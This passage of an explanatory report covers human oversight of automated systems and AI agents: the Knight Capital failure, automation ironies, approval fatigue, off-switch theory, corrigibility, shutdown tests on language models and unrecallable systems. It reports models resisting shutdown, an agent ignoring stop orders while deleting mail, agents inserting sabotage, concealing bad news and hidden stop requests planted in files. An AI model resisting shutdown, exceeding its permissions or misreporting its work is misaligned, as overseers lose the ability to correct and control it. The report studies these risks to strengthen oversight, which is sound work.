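
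When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The monitoring screen where they saw it had no automatic alarms and did not show each account's limits, so staff had to remember them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

**Understanding.** The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where each position came from. They also didn't use the morning's emails to diagnose the fault, although the emails named both the program and the function.

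Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading, and the company lost about $10 million a minute on average. Briefly halting customers' orders would probably have cost far less.

**Acting.** In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made matters worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and new orders now activated it there too. Undoing the latest change is nonetheless a reasonable thing to try when a system fails just after an update.

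Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but nobody had connected it to the controls that let orders through. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have taken effect within about a second and could have stopped the losses.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). An earlier accident had given the firm reason to check its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that fault without checking more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders.

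Samuel's description fits SMARS well, since the program had no will and followed the instructions people had put in. But those people had written the instructions years apart, and nobody at Knight knew what the instructions would do together until the program ran.

### The ironies of automation

A supervisor also needs the skill to step in within the time available. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation tends to take that skill away. She studied people who ran industrial plants and also took examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must then watch for the rare, abnormal cases and handle them.

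Those cases demand more skill than ordinary work, but the supervisor now gets less practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot, correct too far and make the process oscillate. It is then hard for them to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own handling of it. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

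The supervisor also lacks a current picture of what the system is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in response to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Watching for rare faults is close to impossible. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

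The same problem arises in an automated car that relies on its driver to take over in situations it can't handle. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 31 metres a second, so it would cover almost 190 metres while a driver took six seconds to put down a book and take the wheel. Taking the controls is only the last of the four steps, and a driver who has the wheel may still not understand the traffic around him. The carmaker has to plan for slow drivers, because a car that allows only the median takeover time will give half of all drivers too little time.

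In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They cite research in which extended use of automation weakened people's critical thinking and their ability to spot abnormal behaviour, both of which oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve bad actions and later models, which developers often train on human feedback, learn from those approvals. This is a position paper that draws on evidence from many kinds of automation, and it doesn't measure how quickly the supervisor of a particular agent loses skill. The concern is still plausible for the payments company, where the engineer called at two in the morning may not have worked on that code by hand for a year.

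### What people approve

Over-reliance means accepting what a system does when the person should have questioned it. This is hard to avoid with AI agents because they produce so much material to check. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. An average adult reads about 5.3 tokens a second, so reading ten minutes of continuous output would take between an hour and an hour and a half, before any checking.

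They also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that their coding agents had inserted into the code. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts, so a better alarm would have been of limited help. Two-thirds of the failures were due to minimal review of the code.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the decision step more directly. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

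Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants had fewer prompts to deal with, but they blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

A final group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always act, must ask first or must never act. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about.

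Some approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Nearly everyone allowed it. The simulation also put no real money or data at risk. Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, so assignment to groups was not fully random, and the difference between this group and the one with the model reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment can't explain why the rule-writers approved more. It does show that a person's sense of control is a poor test of her actual control, since participants reported high control under all three arrangements.

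Real accidents follow a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and some had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Experienced users of coding agents choose this setting more often than new users do. In 31 of the 105, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often people catch a bad action.

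Approval given by habit also misleads anyone who uses it as evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the online shop's manager has approved two hundred refund drafts in a row, she may have stopped reading them.

### One supervisor, several agents

Many developers now supervise several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at their own research organisation, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at the same time. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight sessions, except for one who had used a cloud service to run small, separate jobs in 20 sessions. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was doing what.

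Suppose each agent needs a decision every 15 minutes and each decision takes the developer five minutes. One agent takes up a third of her time, and three take up all of it. Four would need 80 minutes of attention every hour. If the agents wait for her, they only work more slowly. If they carry on without an answer, she falls further behind, and the intervention window for a problem may close while she is dealing with another agent.

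Long and colleagues built a tool to make this supervision easier. It helps developers plan which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did matched coding tasks with and without it. They completed tickets at a 63% higher rate with the tool, switched between sessions less, and supervised one more agent on average at the busiest moment.

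But developers using the dashboard did not report feeling significantly more in control or being significantly more successful at redirecting the agents. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result makes sense. The dashboard helps developers notice sooner that an agent needs input, but they have to read the code to understand whether its work is right. A developer who uses the time saved to run another agent may have less time to understand each one.

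### What helps, and what it costs

Asking a person fewer questions helps only if the important ones still reach them. In Yan's experiment, the model reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, and people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. The operator then depends on the reviewer to choose the right prompts. It sent people every action that mattered, but the experiment used one fixed set of decisions, and Yan cites other tests in which automated permission systems missed some cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be reversed. It also recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as deny a single action, so they don't have to keep refusing slight variations of the same idea.

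Some failures take only seconds, which is too fast for a person to respond to a prompt. Bainbridge concluded that such systems need a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Limits on total spending, deletions per hour or orders sent can stop an agent before anyone understands what went wrong. The payments company could also have its agent stop whenever it tries to leave the payments code.

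Automatic limits sometimes stop legitimate work. Knight's $2 million limit might have halted customers' orders on a busy but normal day, since the account held positions of several kinds. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't switch off, so their automatic response has to be a safe way of continuing. Limits also cover only the harms someone thought of, and somebody has to check that the limits still work.

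The limit must be in the software that carries out the agent's actions, because the model might not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Even a limit in the software can fail if it relies on another model to recognise dangerous actions. When Yan simulated "never" rules with a language model that sorted tools by what they do, the rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

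Making actions reversible gives a person more time to step in. If the online shop holds every refund for 24 hours before sending the money, a manager who gets a daily report has time to cancel the bad ones, though customers wait an extra day. The hold has to last longer than she takes to notice a problem, so it would be of little use if she only saw a report on Mondays. Some actions can't be reversed, such as publishing a customer's private messages, because deleting the post won't make people forget what they read.

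An operator can also slow the agent down. Bainbridge observed that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate and by methods the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. Slowing the agent gives up some of the speed the operator wanted from it, so it makes most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

People need practice as well. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where this is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue. These measures take skilled people away from other work, which is hardest to justify for a system that almost never fails, although its supervisors get the least practice from the job itself. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*,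 Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures and design can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. In Bainbridge's own example, a company trains its operators to follow written instructions and then relies on them to think for themselves in situations the instructions don't cover.

An operator can test whether its people are fast enough by staging a fault in a copy of the system and timing each of the four steps. The test should include a night shift and a supervisor who is busy with other agents, because someone who is tested at noon and expects the fault will respond much faster than someone facing a real one. The slowest responses are more informative than the average. But staged faults cause problems if they become too frequent or appear in live work. Bainbridge warned that supervisors who see artificial failures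 too often will stop trusting the system, and may then spend their time redoing its work.

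## Checking whether the system would let itself be stopped

A supervisor who notices a problem in time still needs the system to stop when she tells it to. A system can have a reason to keep running even if nobody has programmed it with a wish to survive, because it can't reach its goal once it has stopped.

### Staying on as a sub-goal

Staying on is a sub-goal that serves nearly any goal, as Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain that even a robot that doesn't care whether it lives or dies must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. Co-author Stuart Russell's example is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

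Suppose the payments company's engineer tells her coding agent to stop at midnight, when 28 of the 40 tests pass. An agent that ranks its options only by how many tests will pass in the morning will rank continuing above stopping, even if it has no fear of death and no concept of itself.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, and that some, such as respecting what people want, may conflict with staying on. If the coding agent also gives enough weight to obeying the engineer, it will prefer to stop. Omohundro's argument identifies a pressure towards resisting shutdown, but how a system behaves also depends on its other goals and how much weight it gives each.

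### What the theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the system can never leave.

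Suppose a system can settle in any of four states. One is "off" and the other three are different ways of running. If the only goal is to maximize average reward over unlimited time, the best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the states in 24 different orders, and "off" gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With 999 ways of running instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the orders.

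Turner and colleagues prove that if you rearrange any reward function across the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in the off state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of outcomes by staying alive and only one by dying immediately. They conclude that agents that maximise reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

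The proof assumes a finite number of states, a system that can see which state it is in, an optimal policy, and rewards that count equally however late they arrive. Real systems seldom meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the system can't see the whole situation, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they don't prove it.

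The theorem also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we learn little about how a system will behave from what happens under most rearrangements of its values. Most rearrangements of the letters in a recipe are nonsense, but the recipe itself makes sense because someone wrote it deliberately.

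In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the theorem to trained systems. As Thorstad describes their argument, they assume that training determines what a system does in situations it has already met, and that the system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits. In a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, most of those functions favour another option. Thorstad rejects the second assumption because systems generalise from what they have learned. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never come across one. He is probably right about stop requests that resemble the ones in training, but an operator can't assume he is right about unusual requests.

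### The off-switch game

Turner's optimal agent pursues a fixed reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead studied a robot that tries to do what is good for a person but is uncertain what that is. In their game, the robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

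Suppose the action is replacing the outdated library. The robot thinks this is worth +10 with probability 0.8, and −20 with probability 0.2 because it might break the checkout. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the person always judges correctly, she allows the replacement when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

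The robot gains 4 by deferring because her decision gives it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes of the action.

People make mistakes, as the last section showed. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, she allows a good replacement with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

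0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If she tosses a coin, *e* is one half and deferring is worth 2, so the robot does better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

The two kinds of mistake have different effects. If the supervisor stops good actions with probability *a* and allows bad ones with probability *b*, deferring is worth 8 − 8*a* − 4*b*. A tired supervisor who approves everything has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which makes deferring worth 4, the same as acting at once. The robot then has no reason to bypass her, but she also provides no protection. A nervous supervisor who stops every bad action but also more than half of the good ones gives the robot a reason to bypass her, because deferring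 is then worth less than 4.

A robot that is certain of its own judgement gains nothing by deferring to a person. If it is sure the replacement is worth 10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that she makes a mistake. Near-certainty has almost the same effect. At 99% confidence that the replacement is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot defers only if she errs less than 2% of the time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that such a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

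Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty reduces what the robot achieves, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. For example, a coding agent that asked about every line would be easy to stop but not very useful.

The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the robot could find out for itself whether the library works, it might do better to stop her from switching it off until it knew. Later papers relax other simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps.

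### When the system's beliefs are wrong

The robot in the off-switch game may be uncertain, but its probabilities are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they aren't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general form of the game, in which a system learns what a person wants by observing her.)

In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the system score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends.

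The fault and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if the payoff were the maximum of 2 in every other case, that would add only 1.9, so people would do better not to run the system. A stop button that the system can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates a higher expected payoff from ignoring it.

If the designers instead hard-code the system to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. She then gets 1 in the 90% of cases where it works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But in another version of the example, the system can avoid the situations where the shutdown button works, and the expected loss comes back.

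Operators most need an off switch when something in the system has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the beliefs that were supposed to make it defer. Designers therefore can't treat Hadfield-Menell's theorem as a substitute for a working off switch, though this doesn't refute the theorem. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified piece of shutdown code than on the system having a complete set of correct beliefs.

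### Corrigibility and the proposed remedies

A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. According to Thorstad's summary of "Corrigibility" (2015), by Nate Soares and three co-authors, a corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. A coding agent that stops on command but does nothing when it notices that the stop command is broken meets only some of these requirements.

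#### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 that designers should compensate a system for being stopped. If it expects a reward of 10 for finishing its task, it also gets 10 for shutting down, so it has nothing to gain by resisting.

Soares and his co-authors tried to build a corrigible system along these lines. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. This safety is fragile because any small advantage can break the tie. Carey gives an example in which the system could put the button's hardware or computing power to another use. The system avoids the button if this brings even a trivial benefit, but not if avoiding it carries a slight disadvantage.

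A reward above 10 causes the opposite problem, because the system then shuts itself down even when it is working properly. An indifferent system also has no reason to repair a broken button. Carey found no satisfactory version of indifference for his examples and left the problem open.

#### Safely interruptible learning

A system that learns by trial and error can come to avoid being stopped without planning to. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a short route and 6 for a long one, but staff stop it on half of its short trips, and it gets nothing for those. If the robot judges each route by its average reward, it scores the short route at 5 and switches to the long one, where nobody stops it.

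"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, treats a stop as an outside override of the robot's choice. Some learning methods, called off-policy, judge an action by the best that could follow it, regardless of what the robot did next. A robot that learns this way still scores the short route at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that off-policy methods can learn the same best policy as they would without interruptions, as long as people limit how often they interrupt.

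This solves a narrower problem than the off-switch game does. It keeps interruptions from distorting what a system learns, but it doesn't give a system that plans ahead a reason to leave its off switch alone.

#### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" (2024) proves that the difficulty with indifference is general. He considers a system that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose continuing to run is worth 8 to the system, being stopped is worth 3, and somebody will press the button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone is worth 5.5 on average, while reducing the probability to 0.1 is worth 7.5, so the system reduces it. If it valued being stopped more than continuing to run, it would try to cause the press. Even a slight preference for either outcome leads it to interfere.

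The theorem rests on six assumptions. Thorstad accepts five for the sake of argument and questions the sixth, which is that the system cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, so a system that cares about people's wishes may want to stop once somebody has asked. This is a good reply for a system with roughly the right values, but Carey's faulty system would still ignore the request.

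Thornley proposes a system that has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent, because a small bonus would tip an indifferent system but not one that lacks a preference. For example, someone torn between a career in law and one in music may not regard them as equally good, and an extra $100 from the law firm wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two careers were exactly tied. Between two runs of the same length, Thornley's system has ordinary preferences, so it still tries to do good work for as long as it runs.

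Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to choose between game lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent gets 100, while one that chooses the length at random averages 50.5. In practice, the loss depends on who should decide how long a task runs. An operator who sets the length of each session herself loses little, but one who wants the agent to ask for more time when the work would benefit from it loses more.

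*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. The combination might correct some weaknesses of each, but designers would then have to get both right.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Operators can't predict what a particular language model will do from proofs about ideal agents. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they sent the model a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

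According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had not been told to allow it. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told to put shutdown above everything else.

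In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They took 150 recorded coding sessions from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of conversations with real developers. They inserted a request to stop, using six wordings and ten positions in each session, and asked each of seven models to respond, for a total of 63,000 tests.

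In the main tests, the instructions named a trusted operator, and the model could check whether a request carried that operator's digital signature. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another set they hid a stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, where the right response was to ignore it. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

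| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

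Without a signature check, an operator may have to choose between a model that ignores genuine requests to stop and one that anybody can stop by editing a file. Fable 5 ignored nearly every hidden request, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most requests of both kinds.

The signature check may not fully explain the lower rates, because models with the check also received a list of permitted responses that included stopping, which may have made the request clearer. Grok 4.6's low rate also doesn't prove that it is more willing to stop than Grok 4, because Palisade's test was so different.

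Models may resist the shutdown of other AI models as well as their own. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models.

### Unclear instructions or an unfinished task

In Palisade's original test, the model had a task to finish and a warning that it was about to shut down, but it had not been told which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind suspected that these unclear instructions explained the results, so they repeated a version of the test with three models and made the priority explicit. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the instructions also included how to let the shutdown go ahead. It did not return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

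That is good evidence against a wish to survive, which ought to produce more resistance when the shutdown is permanent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried announcing the shutdown only after the models had finished their task. The models complied every time, though a system that wanted to survive would still have had a reason to resist.

A model that keeps running to finish its maths problems is doing what Omohundro predicted, because his argument doesn't depend on a wish to survive. To tell whether unclear instructions or the unfinished task caused the resistance, researchers have to leave the task unfinished and make the instructions completely clear. Unclear instructions were probably the cause if the resistance then disappears, while the unfinished task is more likely if it persists.

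Biyani and colleagues come closest to this test, and their results are mixed. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Doubt about who sent the request does not easily explain that response. But the overall rate of non-compliance was 1.4%, so these cases make up fewer than one in a hundred SWE-chat responses.

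Other failures do look like misunderstandings. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), while 22.0% put the task first. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. The reason a model states may not be why it behaved as it did.

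Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. In the main tests, models complied most often when the message said the team had cancelled the task, which left nothing to finish. On SWE-bench, they complied least often when the message warned that they had nearly used up their token budget, and Kimi K3 took one such warning as a reason to hurry. Both results fit the unfinished-task explanation. However, that explanation is incomplete, because in the tests without a signature check, models complied most often with an order from a human overseer.

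Explicit instructions are easy for operators to give, but they don't always work. Grok 4's results show that they may have to be very explicit. They also have to cover the situation that arises, and an operator who remembers to write "allow shutdown" may not think to write "don't start another job after I ask you to stop". Thorstad adds that Palisade's task involved no significant harm, so its results are weak evidence about whether a model would resist in a catastrophe. It would be equally risky to conclude from the low rates in these tests that a model wouldn't resist in one. Both sets of tests gave the model its goal in the instructions, and a system that had acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently.

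### Running a stop test

An operator can test its own system by stopping a copy of it in the middle of real work. The results depend on when the stop request arrives, so one test isn't enough. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, while on Terminal-Bench it peaked around the middle. The payments company should stop its agent at several points, word the requests as its engineers would at two in the morning, and include some forged requests that the agent ought to ignore.

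A system that stops in all 100 tests may still ignore a few percent of stop requests. If each test is independent and the system fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 tests, this chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3%. An agent that ignores one request in forty has about an 8% chance of passing all 100.

A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark sessions scored about 0.95 or higher, while the sessions with real developers scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine transcripts. An operator's own past sessions are therefore better test material than a published benchmark.

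The operator also has to check that the work has stopped. Biyani and colleagues counted it as a success when a model chose to stop in its reply, but the process can keep running after that reply. They also didn't test whether a model would try to keep people from asking it to stop. An agent could get a perfect score and still avoid being stopped by leaving bad news out of its progress reports, so that nobody saw a reason to stop it. To detect this, the operator needs records that the agent doesn't write.

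Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a language-model agent relies on a harness to carry out every action, so the operator can have the harness stop calling the model without the model's agreement. This arrangement is close to the small piece of verified shutdown code that Carey recommends. It works only if the agent can't change the harness, and it doesn't end jobs that the agent has already started on other machines.

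## Recognising systems built so that nobody can recall them

Some people deliberately build systems they won't be able to stop. A buyer or regulator can often recognise such a system before it runs by asking who could stop it, who could change what it does, and who could find the machines it runs on. A builder can give up some of these powers and keep others. For example, a drone's crew can't stop or redirect it once the radio link is lost, but they may still know where it is heading.

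### Why people give up control

A developer may give up control of a trading program so that strangers will trust it with their money. She can promise not to take their deposits, but they are safer if she has no way to do so. On a blockchain, anyone who knows a secret number called a private key can spend the money it protects, so she can let the program generate the key somewhere she can't read it. Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents for *Trustless Autonomy* (2025) and found that trust was the main motive. One said that people trust an agent with its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off everything it holds.

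Designers sometimes build systems to run without human control because operators won't be able to reach them or react in time. An underwater vehicle that will be out of contact for weeks has to choose its own course, and a drone that loses its radio link to enemy jamming must either abandon its mission or continue alone. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and is first detected 9 kilometres from a ship will hit it in 30 seconds, which leaves the crew little time to approve each defensive shot.

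Giving up control can also be a legal strategy. In 2001 American courts ordered the file-sharing service Napster to block copyrighted songs. Napster could attempt this because its servers held the index of what people were sharing. Two later companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that worked without such an index. They argued that they couldn't be liable for copying they had no power to see or stop. An appeals court agreed in 2004, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2005 that the companies could be liable anyway, because they had encouraged people to infringe copyright.

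Other builders want a system that the authorities can't seize or shut down. Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, wrote in November 2008 that governments are good at shutting down centrally controlled networks like Napster, but that networks without a centre seemed to be surviving.

A few people believe that AI systems should be free of human permission. In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an agent that he said funds its own operation, improves itself and copies itself. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports his argument that AI is now held back by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied that Ethereum exists to free people, not to create something else that does as it likes while people's situation stays the same or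 gets worse.

| Motive | Example | Power given up, and by whom | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible promise | tee_hee_he, an agent with its own social-media account and wallet | The developers could not act as the agent | Yes, a timer gave them a way back in |
| Lost communication | Underwater vehicle | The crew cannot stop, redirect or locate it | Yes, when contact returns |
| Speed | A ship's automatic missile defence | The crew no longer approves each shot | Yes, by switching it off, but not for shots already fired |
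| Avoiding liability | Grokster and StreamCast | The companies had no index through which to block files | Only if users installed different software |
| Resisting seizure | Bitcoin | Its creator cannot stop or change the network alone | Only if most of the people who run it adopt new software |
| Belief that AI should be free | Automaton | The developer does not approve each action or payment | Yes, if its money runs out or its suppliers cut it off |

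The description of tee_hee_he comes from *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026). Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains that Automaton stops running when its wallet is empty.

In several of these cases, somebody other than the builder could still step in. A developer who has thrown away a key can't stop her program, but the company that hosts it may be able to. Anyone judging a system that its makers call unstoppable should list everything it depends on, including its servers, model, accounts and money, and find out who could withdraw each one.

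### Two programs that spread by themselves

Around 1980, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built a program, called a worm, that copied itself from one computer to another (Shoch and Hupp, 1982, *The "Worm" Programs*). Each part of a worm, called a segment, ran on a different machine, and the centre had more than 100 machines that mostly stood idle at night. Segments sent one another regular reports. If one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it. The researchers limited what a worm could do. A machine had to accept a request to restart before a worm could use it, and the program contained no code for using a machine's own disk, so it couldn't overwrite anyone's files.

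One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted and was crashing every machine that loaded it. Each crash would have left the worm a segment short, so it would have tried to load another machine. They couldn't tell which machines were still running the worm, and some machines were in locked rooms.

They had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. From a separate program, they sent a message over the network that ordered every segment to stop, and all of them did. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

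An emergency stop of this kind works only on segments that the message can reach. Breaks in the network could also make a worm grow, because the segments on each side would lose contact with the others and start replacements. Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a program that logged what each segment did and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a limit. After the early tests the worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

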